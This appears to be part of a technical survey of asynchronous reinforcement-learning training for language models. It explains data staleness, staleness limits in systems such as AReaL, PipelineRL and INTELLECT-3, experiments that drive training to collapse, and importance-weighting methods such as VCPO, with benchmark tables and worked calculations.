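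| Model and task | Hours, AReaL | Hours, synchronous AReaL | Hours, verl | Score, AReaL | Score, synchronous AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, maths | 14.8 | 41.0 | 33.6 | 42.2 | 42.0 |
| 7 billion, maths | 25.4 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| 14 billion, programming | 21.9 | 48.8 | 44.4 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| 32 billion, programming | 31.1 | 51.1 | 46.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |

AReaL's headline speed-up of 2.77 times is for the smallest model, compared with AReaL's own synchronous mode. verl was faster than that mode, and AReaL was 2.3 times as fast as verl on the smallest model and 1.5 times as fast on the largest. The verl times are estimated from its measured processing speed. Scores were about the same with and without waiting, so asynchronous training reduced accuracy little or not at all on these tasks.

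To find out how much staleness the method tolerates, Fu and colleagues trained the smallest model with different values of η, using both ordinary and decoupled PPO. The table shows the scores on AIME 2024. The model trained synchronously scored 42.0.

| Maximum staleness η | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
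| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Decoupled PPO stayed within about a point of synchronous training with staleness limits up to η = 8, but lost five points without a limit. The method therefore needs a staleness limit as well as the new objective. Ordinary PPO did worse at η = 4 than at η = 8 on this test and three others, so the harm did not grow steadily with staleness, though one unlucky run could explain the dip. Because η is measured in training steps, and each step contains several gradient updates, a limit of 8 allows a lag of more than eight updates.

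### In-flight updates in PipelineRL

PipelineRL sends new weights to the actors after every gradient update. The actors pause only for the transfer, then continue the same answers. Piché and colleagues call these in-flight weight updates. As in the earlier ten-minute example, a finished answer contains tokens from several versions of the model, starting with the oldest version.

If finished answers do not have to wait, the maximum lag, measured in updates, is the time needed to write the longest answer divided by the time needed for an update, rounded up. Faster training therefore increases the lag of the beginnings of answers, even though the answers take no longer to write. Piché and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of GPUs, with the same batch size, doubles the lag of the earliest tokens.

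In conventional training, the actors generate enough answers for G updates, and the learner then makes those updates one after another. The first batch is fresh, but the last is G − 1 updates old when the learner uses it. In PipelineRL, every batch contains the same mixture of older tokens from the beginnings of answers and fresher tokens from their ends.

In-flight updates also shorten the time an actor can keep a dangerous habit after the learner has trained it away. However, the text already written remains and may still influence what the model does next.

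### The stored attention state

Generation software stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. These results are keys (K) and values (V), two sets of numbers that the model's attention mechanism looks up. Both depend on the weights, so after an update the cache still holds results that the new weights would not have produced.

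AReaL recalculates the cache with the new weights before it continues an answer. PipelineRL keeps the old cache, which saves time, but it then computes the next token by applying new weights to old intermediate results. The token's probability may therefore not match that of any single version of the model. The importance ratio can still correct for this if the actor records the probability it used to sample the token.

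Piché and colleagues tested how much the old cache matters. They trained a 7-billion-weight model for 222 updates and saved the weights after each one. They then imitated in-flight updates on answers of up to 2,048 tokens, changing the weights about every 64 tokens, and compared the resulting probabilities with those of the newest version. Answers written by a mix of versions stayed close to the newest version, while answers written entirely by an old version moved further from it as the lag grew. Keeping the old cache made the mixed answers only slightly worse. The result may not hold for answers of tens of thousands of tokens, where old results can stay in the cache much longer.

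### Learning speed against conventional training

Piché and colleagues split learning speed into two factors:

reward gained per hour = reward gained per answer × answers processed per hour

Conventional training can process more answers per hour with a larger G, because each GPU works on more answers at once. But a larger G also makes the data older, which eventually reduces how much the model learns from each answer.

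The PipelineRL experiments trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 17,000 maths problems, with 1,024 answers per update. On 128 GPUs, PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with G = 32, the largest value at which conventional training remained stable. Conventional training diverged at G = 64. Almost all of the speedup came from processing more answers per hour. Per answer, PipelineRL learned as well as conventional training with G = 8 or 16, while conventional training with G = 32 eventually fell behind.

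The twofold gain is partly an estimate, though. Piché and colleagues simulated conventional training with a modified version of PipelineRL and calculated its speed on 128 GPUs from measurements on fewer machines.

Some tokens in PipelineRL were more than 50,000 answers old, or about 49 updates. That is older than anything in conventional training with G = 32, yet the data was about as close to on-policy as with G = 8. Piché and colleagues measured this with the effective sample size,

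(Σw)² / (N Σw²)

where w is the importance weight of each of N samples. It equals 1 if all the weights are equal, as they are for fresh data, and it falls when a few samples dominate. In the example with left and right, eight weights of 0.625 and two of 2.5 give 0.64, so the ten old rollouts are worth about 6.4 fresh ones. PipelineRL's high value suggests that its oldest tokens are a poor guide to how stale the data is as a whole. Piché and colleagues leave open whether the constant lag at the start of long answers does harm in some tasks.

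### Staleness limits in other systems

AReaL prevents staleness by holding back new requests, but a system can also let the actors run freely and discard answers that become too old. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule for a model with 106 billion weights, trained by Prime Intellect. The actors receive in-flight updates, and the system discards any answer generated by more than eight versions of the model.

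This limit is loose in practice. A training step took about 25 minutes, so an answer would have to run for roughly three hours to span nine versions. The rule counts the versions that contributed to an answer, so any wait after the answer is finished does not count towards the limit. Without in-flight updates, each step would have taken more than twice as long.

INTELLECT-3 also relies on masking. A token contributes to the update only if its importance ratio is between 0.5 and 5. If any token's ratio is below 0.00001, the learner drops the whole answer. The team found masking critical because the training and generation software gave different probabilities even with the same weights.

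Apple's *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has two separate limits. Reload staleness determines how often the actors fetch new weights, and acceptance staleness determines the oldest version whose answers the learner may use. The team trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on programming problems, with actors that fetched every 16th version. Raising the acceptance limit from 16 to 32 cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds. The reward gained per step was similar, so the model learned considerably more per hour.

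Suppose the actors load version 0 of the weights and next fetch weights at version 16. If the learner accepts answers up to 16 versions old, the answers from version 0 expire soon after the actors reload, and the learner has to wait for new ones. With a limit of 32, the learner can train on the remaining old answers while new ones are generated.

| System | How it limits staleness | Setting |
|---|---|---|
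| AReaL | Delays new requests | 4 training steps for programming, 8 for maths |
| PipelineRL | Frequent updates, with no fixed limit | Lag depends on the speed of generation and training |
| INTELLECT-3 | Discards answers written by too many versions | 8 versions |
| RLAX | Rejects answers from versions that are too old | Usually 32, with new weights every 16 versions |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because fully synchronous training corresponds to 0 in AReaL and 1 in RLAX, and a version can stand for one gradient update or several. The safe limit also depends on the task. In a test with a smaller model and ten training examples, Zhou and colleagues found that high staleness slowed learning per step and that the model took more total time to reach its best level. They recommend trial runs before any large experiment.

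### Staleness from generating and from waiting

PACE, the filter that Li and colleagues designed, treats the age an answer gains while the model writes it differently from the age it gains in the buffer. They write the mean age of an answer's tokens as

mean of (c − v) + (j − c)

where v is the version that wrote a token, c is the learner's version when the answer is finished and j is its version when it uses the answer. If the answer in the ten-minute example, with its mean age of 5.5 updates on completion, then waits for three more, its total age is 8.5.

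When the actors produced more than the learner could use, finished answers piled up and waiting staleness rose, while generation staleness stayed roughly constant. A larger backlog cannot speed up a learner that is already fully occupied, so PACE sets a target for the number of finished answers waiting and discards the surplus. If the target is 100 and 125 are waiting, it aims to discard 25/125, or 20%, and it averages this rate over time to avoid sudden changes.

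To decide which answers to discard, PACE gives each one a score:

score = waiting staleness + F × generation staleness

F lies between 0 and 1. The system sets it by recalculating the probabilities of the unfinished text after a weight update and measuring how much they have changed compared with other recent answers. If they have hardly changed, F is close to 0. For example, a long answer with a generation staleness of 6, a waiting staleness of 1 and an F of 0.1 scores 0.1 × 6 + 1 = 1.6. A short answer with a generation staleness of 1, a waiting staleness of 3 and an F of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.5, so PACE would discard the short one first. Ranking by total age would discard the long one first, because its total is 7 and the short one's is 4. PACE therefore avoids rejecting hard problems simply because they need long answers.

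Li and colleagues tested PACE on six mathematics benchmarks. The first column of scores is for Qwen3-8B answering directly, and the second is for a smaller model that could run code as it worked.

| Training method | Average score, direct answers | Average score, with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| PACE, ranking by total age | 39.2 | 45.8 |
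| PACE, ignoring waiting time | 36.2 | 44.2 |
| PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

Leaving waiting time out of the ranking removed the whole benefit for direct answers but only part of it for the model with code. Discarding some of the surplus can therefore help even with an incomplete ranking, at least on longer tasks. In a separate timing test on six GPUs, PACE took 28 seconds per update, compared with 26 without the filter and 97 for synchronous training. The scores come from the best checkpoint in each run's first 300 steps, chosen using the same benchmarks that produced the scores, so PACE's 0.2-point lead over synchronous training on direct answers means little. Its lead over unfiltered training is much larger.

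### Planning for long answers

Other systems try to reduce the backlog earlier by managing long answers. Li and colleagues describe DORA, a 2026 system that allows only a limited range of model versions and moves the range forward once it has collected every answer from the oldest version. This keeps long answers in the training data, but a single slow answer can delay the move. APRIL sets unfinished answers aside and resumes them in a later round. Laminar moves long answers to other machines while they are still being generated, according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026).

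Chikhi and colleagues' own system, ASP, plans the order of questions before training starts. It uses a small language model to predict the length of each answer, then groups questions with similar predictions so that their answers finish at about the same time. If one group contained three answers of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000, only a third of the available token slots would be used. Sorting the whole dataset from short to long would reduce this waste, but the short answers would arrive faster than the learner could use them and grow stale. Later, the learner would have to wait for the long ones. ASP therefore alternates groups of short and long answers to give the learner a steady supply.

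This scheduling reduced the average time per iteration by 10.9% compared with the same asynchronous system without it. The predictor stays fixed during training, which worked in Chikhi and colleagues' main run because the average answer length changed by only 1.6%. A fixed predictor may work less well when a model is first learning to reason, since Piché and colleagues note that answers then become much longer.

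## Experiments that drive asynchronous training to collapse

AReaL and similar systems cap staleness at a value that engineers tune by hand. Two papers from 2026 deliberately drove training to collapse to find out when it happens and whether warning signs precede it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Staleness-Learning Rate Scaling Laws for Asynchronous RLHF*, varied staleness and the learning rate together. *GAC* kept the learning rate fixed and examined the directions of successive gradients. The papers share two authors and use the same training software, verl, but they disagree on how staleness affects an unstable run and how early one can predict a collapse.

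### Staleness times learning rate

Song and colleagues trained two small open models from Meta, the Llama-3.2 versions with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its result exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. They used plain GRPO, with clipping at 0.2 as the only correction for old data.

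The actors fetched new weights after every S updates, with S set to 8, 16 or 32. The lag therefore grew by one with each update, from 0 right after each fetch to S − 1 just before the next. With S = 8, the average lag was 3.5 updates.

Song and colleagues tested each S with four learning rates η and recorded the first set of fetched weights whose answers showed an abrupt, severe drop in reward. The table gives the number of fetches up to that point, then the number of updates.

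| Model | S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 8 | 4 | 8 | stable | stable |
| Llama 1B and 3B | 16 | 2 | 4 | 10 | stable |
| Llama 1B and 3B | 32 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| *Updates at collapse, Llama* | | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 4 | 8 | 20 | stable |
| *Updates at collapse, Qwen3-8B* | | 64 | 128 | 320 | |

Every Llama run with a product Sη of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less remained stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling S from 8 to 16 halved the highest stable learning rate in the table, much as doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe step in the delayed quadratic.

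In four longer runs with S = 32 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3B model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. The highest of these rates gives a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, which narrows the boundary for this model at S = 32 to between that and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Among the runs that collapsed, the recorded time of collapse depended only on the learning rate η. It was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η updates, which is 32 updates at the highest rate and 320 at the lowest. At a given learning rate, runs with a larger S made fewer fetches before collapsing but the same number of updates.

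A short trial can miss a later collapse. The 3B model with S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷ improved at first and collapsed only at update 320, so a trial of 200 updates would have made these settings look safe. Song and colleagues recommend testing the chosen settings for as long as the real run will last.

The boundary also limits what asynchronous training can gain. Suppose a system is already close to the boundary and could double its updates per hour by fetching weights half as often. It would then have to halve its learning rate, so the weights could move no further per hour than before.

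The Qwen3-8B runs used a different set of maths problems. Training collapsed after 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ / η updates, twice as many as in the Llama runs, but the run at the lowest learning rate was still stable after about 800 updates. These results support the inverse relation between learning rate and collapse time, but they can't show whether S matters because all the runs used the same value of S.

Song and colleagues ran each setting once, except those for the 3B model at S = 32, which they ran with three random seeds. All three seeds gave the same four recorded collapse times, and no run collapsed within 500 updates at any of the four lower learning rates. The 1B and 3B models also gave identical results throughout, although they trained on the same problems in the same order. Runs ended soon after a collapse, so they don't show whether the reward could have recovered.

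The boundary probably differs between training setups. Li and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with staleness limits of up to eight updates. If the lag equalled the highest limit, the product of learning rate and lag would be 8 × 10⁻⁶, well into the range where the Llama runs collapsed, yet at that limit they mainly describe slower early learning. The actual lag may have been different, because their limit, like AReaL's, applies to outstanding work.

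### How stale data could reinforce drift

Song and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong a stale gradient can be. Let δ be the difference between the average gradient on stale data and the average gradient on fresh data from the current policy. For data that is k updates old,

|δ| ≤ C k η U

where U is the largest size an update can have before the learning rate scales it. C measures how sensitive the gradient is to the policy that wrote the answers.

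The proof has two steps. First, k updates can move the weights by at most kηU. Second, each unit of distance between the old and new weights changes the gradient by at most C. The gradient changes partly because the old policy generates different answers, and partly because its probabilities and rewards enter the importance ratios, the clipping limits and the group averages. Since k is always below S, the error is at most proportional to Sη.

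The bound assumes that gradients are limited in size and change smoothly near the current weights. It does not restrict the direction of the error. An error opposite to the recent movement of the weights slows that movement, while an error in the same direction pushes the learner further from the old policy, which can make the next error larger.

In GRPO, clipping restrains updates, as it does in PPO, but dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can amplify them. Suppose the old policy solved a hard problem 10% of the time and the current one solves it 40% of the time. In a large group, the old policy's standard deviation is 0.3, so dividing by it multiplies the learning signal by 3.3. With fresh data, the standard deviation would be 0.49 and the multiplier about 2.0. The stale data therefore make the learning signal about 1.6 times too strong in the direction in which the policy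 has already improved. On an easy problem, where the success rate has risen from 60% to 90%, the stale multiplier is 2.0 instead of 3.3, so the signal is too weak.

This calculation leaves out clipping and uses the importance ratio of the whole answer. In this simplified setting, the effect disappears for groups of two or three answers. Song and colleagues do not establish which effect is stronger in full GRPO.

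Their feedback model assumes that the reinforcing effect wins. Let s be the speed at which the weights drift in one persistent direction, as a fraction of the optimiser's full speed. If updates cancel out, s is 0. Leaving aside the pull of the task itself, which the model assumes will fade, the drift changes from one cycle to the next according to

s_next = Φ(γs)

where γ is proportional to Sη. The function Φ describes how the optimiser responds to a consistent push. It rises with the push but levels off below 1. One simple choice is Φ(r) = r / √(1 + r²). With γ = 0.5, a drift of 0.1 falls to 0.05, then 0.025, and dies out. With γ = 2, it grows to 0.20, 0.37, 0.59 and 0.76, and settles at 0.87. The drift sustains itself only if γ exceeds 1, which corresponds to a fixed value of Sη.

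The levelling off comes from AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments. Like RMSProp in A3C, AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, and it adds momentum. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign then moves by roughly η at every update, whether the gradient is large or small. Suppose the weights drift by vη per update, and training fails once they are a distance R from their starting point. Training then fails after R/(vη) updates. Halving η doubles this number, which does not depend on S as long as v is the same for every S.

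However, the simple choice of Φ doesn't quite fit the results. With γ at 1.25, the drift is only 60% of full speed, so runs just above the boundary should collapse noticeably later than runs far above it. Yet the 3B run with S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, which was at most 25% above the boundary, followed the same schedule as the others. Song and colleagues show that with a different Φ the drift can jump to a high speed as soon as γ passes the threshold. They did not derive that curve from measurements or claim that such a jump occurred.

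The proofs cover the bias bound, the threshold in the feedback model and the collapse time of a run whose weights drift steadily. Song and colleagues assume that stale gradients reinforce drift in real training, that the drift starts and keeps its direction, and that reward collapses at a certain distance from the starting weights. They list measurements that would test these assumptions, such as comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same weights, but do not report making them.

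### Gradient alignment and GAC

*GAC* looks for signs of instability in the angle between successive gradients. If gₜ is the gradient at update t, the cosine similarity is

cₜ = (gₜ · gₜ₋₁) / (|gₜ| |gₜ₋₁|)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Ten steps of equal length move the weights ten step lengths if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are all at right angles to one another. A high cosine can therefore make training overshoot even if no single update is unusually large.

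In synchronous training of Qwen3-4B, the cosine stayed within 0.05 of zero in 99% of updates after the first 50. For three other models, the share was between 83% and 98%. Stale data made the cosine larger and more erratic. With a lag of 4, it spiked occasionally, and reward and accuracy dropped after the spikes. With a lag of 8, reward and accuracy swung widely, and with a lag of 16 they also fell severely. In a separate comparison, uncorrected training with a lag of 32 collapsed entirely.

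In the paper's theory, the alignment comes from staleness. If the data are old, the error in the gradient depends on how far the weights have moved since the data were generated, and the last update is part of that movement. The error can therefore contain a component of the previous gradient. Like the feedback model, the theory assumes that this component points in the same direction as the previous gradient.

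The remedy, Gradient Alignment Control, treats each new gradient in one of three ways, depending on the size of the cosine:

- Up to 0.05, the update goes ahead unchanged.
- Between 0.05 and 0.3, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one until the cosine is about 0.05.
- At 0.3 or above, the learner skips the update.

Suppose the previous gradient pointed east and the new one has a length of 10, with 2 units east and 9.8 north. Its cosine with the previous gradient is 0.2. GAC multiplies the eastward part by 0.05/0.2, or a quarter, which leaves 0.5 east and 9.8 north. If the new gradient had the same length but 4 units east, the cosine would be 0.4 and the learner would discard the whole gradient. GAC needs little extra computation, but it must keep a copy of the previous gradient in memory.

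The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks, in percent. All the asynchronous runs had a lag of 16. The fourth column gives the better score from two earlier methods for stale data, M2PO and BAPO. M2PO limits how far the policy can move, and BAPO adapts the clipping range.

| Model | Synchronous | Uncorrected | Better of M2PO and BAPO | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.1 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 20.5 |
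| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.7 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0 | 47.1 | 46.8 | 50.2 |

GAC came within a point of synchronous training on all the Qwen models and slightly exceeded it on Llama. It also kept training stable with a lag of 32. On one benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B scored between 24.9% and 27.1% across nine combinations of thresholds. That 2.2-point spread is about as large as GAC's 2.4-point lead over uncorrected training on the same benchmark in the main comparison.

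All these runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so they don't test the simplest alternative, which is to lower it. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with S = 16 collapsed at 10⁻⁶ but trained stably, though more slowly, at 10⁻⁷. GAC also shortens some updates and skips others, which slows changes to the weights much as a lower learning rate does. A comparison at equal average step size would show how much of the benefit comes from removing the aligned part. Without one, the results are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that alignment is a likely cause of collapse and not just a symptom.

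*Stale but Stable* (2026) also finds that asynchronous training with a fixed clipping range becomes more brittle as staleness grows, especially late in a run. Its remedy sets the clipping range according to the staleness of the current batch, without changing the gradient's direction. The paper reports better results than fixed clipping when staleness is high.

### What a longer lag changes

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training in *GAC* became steadily less stable as the lag rose from 4 to 32, but the Llama runs at the same learning rate all had a recorded collapse time of 32, whatever the lag S. These results could both be true, because *GAC* describes how severe the instability was, not when each run collapsed.

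The papers define lag differently. In *GAC*, lag is a fixed number of updates between the policy that wrote the answers and the learner. In the Llama runs, the lag cycled, with an average of (S − 1)/2. If the average lag is what matters, a fixed lag of 8 corresponds to S = 17 and a fixed lag of 16 to S = 33.

This conversion doesn't explain the contrast. The sweep included S = 16 and S = 32, whose average lags of 7.5 and 15.5 are close to the fixed lags of 8 and 16. *GAC* reported wide swings at the shorter lag and severe drops at the longer one, but the recorded collapse time in the sweep was the same for both.

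The way Song and colleagues recorded collapses could hide an effect of lag on when runs collapse. They could see a collapse only in answers from newly fetched weights, so their recorded times are multiples of S. Assuming that a collapsed run stays collapsed until the next fetch, a recorded time of 64 means that the collapse came between updates 57 and 64 if S was 8, but between 33 and 64 if S was 32. The run with S = 8 could have lasted almost twice as long as the one with S = 32. At η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ the uncertainty is smaller. The collapse came between updates 145 and 160 with S = 16, and between 129 and 160 with S = 32, so the first run lasted at most 1.24 times as long as the second.

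A cycling lag also gives the learner fresh data after every fetch, which a fixed lag never does. The runs with a cycling lag still seem to have fared worse, although fresh data should make training more stable. *GAC* does not explain how it produced its lag, and its theory requires only that the lag stay below a maximum. If its lag also cycled, the two definitions of lag would be the same, but the difference in results would remain.

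Other differences in the setup are a more likely explanation. Both papers report training Qwen3-8B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a nominal staleness of 16, and the same batch size, group size and clipping range. The model collapsed at update 64 in the experiments by Song and colleagues, but the uncorrected run in *GAC* finished only 3.9 points below synchronous training.

*GAC* generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens, while Song and colleagues used 1.0. *GAC* also used a small entropy bonus and limited sequences to 2,048 tokens, while the other experiments allowed answers of up to 4,096. Any of these choices could have moved the stability boundary. Qwen3-4B fluctuated only mildly with a lag of 4 and a product of 4 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests that the boundary was higher in *GAC* than in the Llama runs.

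A higher boundary could also explain why longer lags did more damage in *GAC*. In the feedback model, runs just above the boundary may drift at less than full speed, in which case a longer lag makes them drift faster. An experiment to settle the question would have to run both kinds of lag with the same model and settings, and test the current weights after every update.

### How early the gradients give warning

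*GAC* reports that the cosine consistently rises before reward collapses and proposes it as an early indicator. Song and colleagues measured it the same way and found that it often gives little warning.

At learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and above, their collapsing runs had a high cosine for much of their short duration. In the 3B run with S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, close to the boundary, the cosine instead fell to about 0.05 after the initial rise in reward and climbed again only shortly before the collapse at update 320. All three seeds showed this pattern, and so did Qwen3-8B at η = 2 × 10⁻⁷. Stable runs could also start with a high cosine while their reward was rising. So neither a high cosine early in training nor a long period of low values is enough to tell whether a run will collapse.

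The learning rate is a better explanation for this difference than the definition of lag. All the runs in *GAC* used a rate of 10⁻⁶, at which Song and colleagues also found a high cosine through much of the run. The definition of lag is unlikely to explain the difference because, with a cycling lag, most pairs of successive gradients come from answers written by the same version of the model. If anything, the gradients should then be more alike and the warning earlier. The measurements in the two papers are thus compatible, but the early warning may not extend to runs closer to the boundary.

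Song and colleagues suggest that the cosine can miss a drift because it compares raw gradients, while AdamW rescales them before changing the weights. Suppose 1,000 weights have gradients that switch at random between +1 and −1, and another 1,000 always have a gradient of 0.01. The first group dominates the cosine, which averages about 0.0001, so successive gradients look unrelated. But AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, so the second group moves at nearly full speed in the same direction at every update.

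The updates that AdamW applies would show such a drift more directly. But momentum makes consecutive updates similar even in a healthy run, so a useful test would have to compare updates further apart.

The late rise may also make GAC less effective as a remedy, because the method intervenes only when the cosine exceeds 0.05. In the 3B run near the boundary, the cosine settled at about that level, so GAC would have changed little until shortly before the collapse. Song and colleagues did not use GAC in their runs, so it is unclear whether intervening that late would have prevented collapse.

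## Reweighting old answers and the VCPO experiments

The Llama runs that collapsed had only clipping as protection against old data. Importance ratios can in principle correct for it exactly, but on long answers the correction is so noisy that it can destabilise training. Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep most of the correction while limiting the noise.

### Why exact correction fails on long text

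The exact correction weights each answer by the product of its token ratios, so tiny changes compound. For a 1,000-token answer, the weight is about 147 if every token has become 0.5% more likely, and about 0.007 if every token has become 0.5% less likely. One answer can count about 22,000 times as much as another.

The effective sample size, which the PipelineRL experiments gave as a share of the batch, shows how much such uneven weights cost. As a number of answers, it is

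ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a batch has seven answers with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20. The weights add up to 27 and their squares to 407, so the effective sample size is 27²/407, or about 1.8. If the weights are unrelated to the gradients, the weighted average of the eight answers' gradients is as noisy as a plain average of about 1.8 fresh ones.

In real text some tokens become more likely and others less, so part of the change cancels out. As a simple model, suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical token has become about 5% more or less likely. The variances add, so for a 1,000-token answer the logarithm of the whole ratio has a variance of 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5. If this logarithm follows a bell curve, the effective sample size of a large batch is e^−2.5 times its actual size, or about 8%. The same calculation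 gives 78% for answers of 100 tokens and 0.005% for answers of 4,000.

### Token, whole-answer and geometric-mean ratios

GRPO's token ratios avoid these huge products, but they leave out changes in the probability of the rest of the answer. More data does not remove the resulting error.

For example, suppose a model first chooses method A or method B and then carries it out. The old policy chose each method half the time, and it carried out A correctly 20% of the time and B 50% of the time. The learner policy now succeeds with A 90% of the time but is otherwise unchanged. The token that chooses the method therefore has a ratio of 1, and the old answers still make A look worse than B, so the update makes A less likely even though it is now the better method. Using more old answers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

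The whole-answer ratio corrects this. Successful answers that use A get a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and failed ones get 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The estimated success rate of A becomes 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, or 90%.

A third option is the geometric mean of the token ratios. For T tokens, this is the T-th root of their product, so 1,000 ratios of 1.005 have a geometric mean of 1.005, while their product is 147. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clips this mean for the whole answer. The geometric mean is much less noisy than the product, but it removes most of the correction. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 4.5 and the others have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is only 1.0015.

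### Truncation and masking

Developers can truncate (cap) extreme values of any of these ratios, or mask (drop) the data that has them. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, an undated blog post that surveys developers of open models, lists MiniMax M2.5 as using truncation, and GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Super as using masking. DeepSeek-V3.2 masks more selectively, dropping an answer only if its advantage is negative and the policy has moved too far from it.

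In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared truncation and masking for all three kinds of ratio, with upper limits of 2 and 8. They trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a maximum lag of 12 updates. None of the combinations reliably prevented collapse. Truncating whole-answer ratios at 8 delayed it longest. Masking whole answers removed nearly all of them at both limits, which left almost nothing to learn from. M2PO, which drops tokens until the remaining ratios are close enough to 1, also became unstable. However, Huang and colleagues note that their system mixed data of different ages, while the M2PO experiments had apparently used a fixed lag.

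Staleness may not have caused all of this damage. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran the GSM8K tests on a type of GPU on which earlier work had found larger numerical differences between training and generation software. Each update also used only 64 answers, so a few extreme weights could easily dominate it.

### The collapse at lag 10

Huang and colleagues studied a collapse more closely by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from the MATH collection. Each update used 512 answers that were up to ten updates old, with whole-answer ratios truncated at 8 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The effective sample size declined, then plunged. The gap between the learner policy and the policy that generated the answers widened suddenly, and both the training reward and the accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell sharply. The smaller model showed the same pattern on GSM8K.

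Huang and colleagues conclude that a few heavily weighted answers cause the collapse by making the gradient too noisy. The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove it. The effective sample size is calculated from the same ratios that show how far the policy has moved, so it would also fall if the policy were drifting for some other reason, such as the aligned gradients described in *GAC*. Reducing the noise and checking whether training still collapses gives better evidence.

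### How VCPO works

Variance Controlled Policy Optimization, or VCPO, keeps the whole-answer ratios truncated at 8 and adds two measures against noise. One lowers the learning rate η when the effective sample size falls:

η_new = η √( (ESS / N) / r₀ )

where N is the number of answers in the batch and r₀ is the value of ESS/N for fresh data, which the system measures at the start. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for optimisers such as AdamW, according to which a batch four times as large allows a learning rate twice as high. In the example with eight answers, ESS/N is 0.22. If r₀ is 1, the learning rate falls to 47% of its normal value.

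VCPO calculates the effective sample size before truncation. Truncating first would reduce the weight of 20 to 8 and raise the effective sample size from 1.8 to 3.2, hiding some of the imbalance between the weights. However, the measure does not detect weights that are all equally extreme. If all eight answers had a weight of 20, the effective sample size would be 8 and the learning rate would not change.

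A smaller step also leaves the direction of the update unchanged. After truncation, the heaviest answer in the example still counts for more than the other seven combined. VCPO's other measure addresses this by changing the baseline b, the number that the learner subtracts from every reward. An answer with reward R and gradient g (the gradient of its log-probability) contributes w(R − b)g to the update. The average of wg is zero when the ratios are exact, so a fixed b does not change the expected update. It does change the noise, which depends on the average of w²(R − b)²|g|². Setting the derivative of this with respect to b to zero gives the best value:

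b = Σ w²|g|²R / Σ w²|g|²

Suppose the answer with a weight of 20 and three of the other seven earned a reward of 1, the remaining four earned 0, and all the gradients have the same size. GRPO would subtract the average reward of 0.5, so the heavy answer would contribute 20 × 0.5 = 10 units and each of the others 0.5 units, positive or negative. Ignoring truncation, b = 403/407, or about 0.99. The heavy answer then contributes only about 0.2 units and no longer dominates the update.

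The example also shows a weakness. The proof treats b as a fixed number, but VCPO estimates it from the same batch it then trains on. An answer with a very large weight therefore almost determines its own baseline, which cancels most of the answer's effect. This adds some bias but may also help keep training stable.

Finding b requires the size of each answer's gradient. The obvious method calculates all the gradients twice, which doubles the time for that part of training. VCPO instead keeps two running sums, Σ wRg and Σ wg, and subtracts b times the second from the first once it has calculated b. On a model with 7 billion weights, this made each training step 19% longer and used 14% more memory. Huang and colleagues also tried an estimate of gradient size that needs less computation, based on token probabilities, but training with it eventually collapsed.

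### VCPO compared with synchronous training

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks. Countdown is a set of arithmetic puzzles. In the tool-use task, the model could call outside tools up to five times while solving a maths problem. The scores for that task are on problems from the AIME 2025 competition.

| Task | Maximum lag with VCPO | Score, synchronous | Score, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
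|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| Tool use | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

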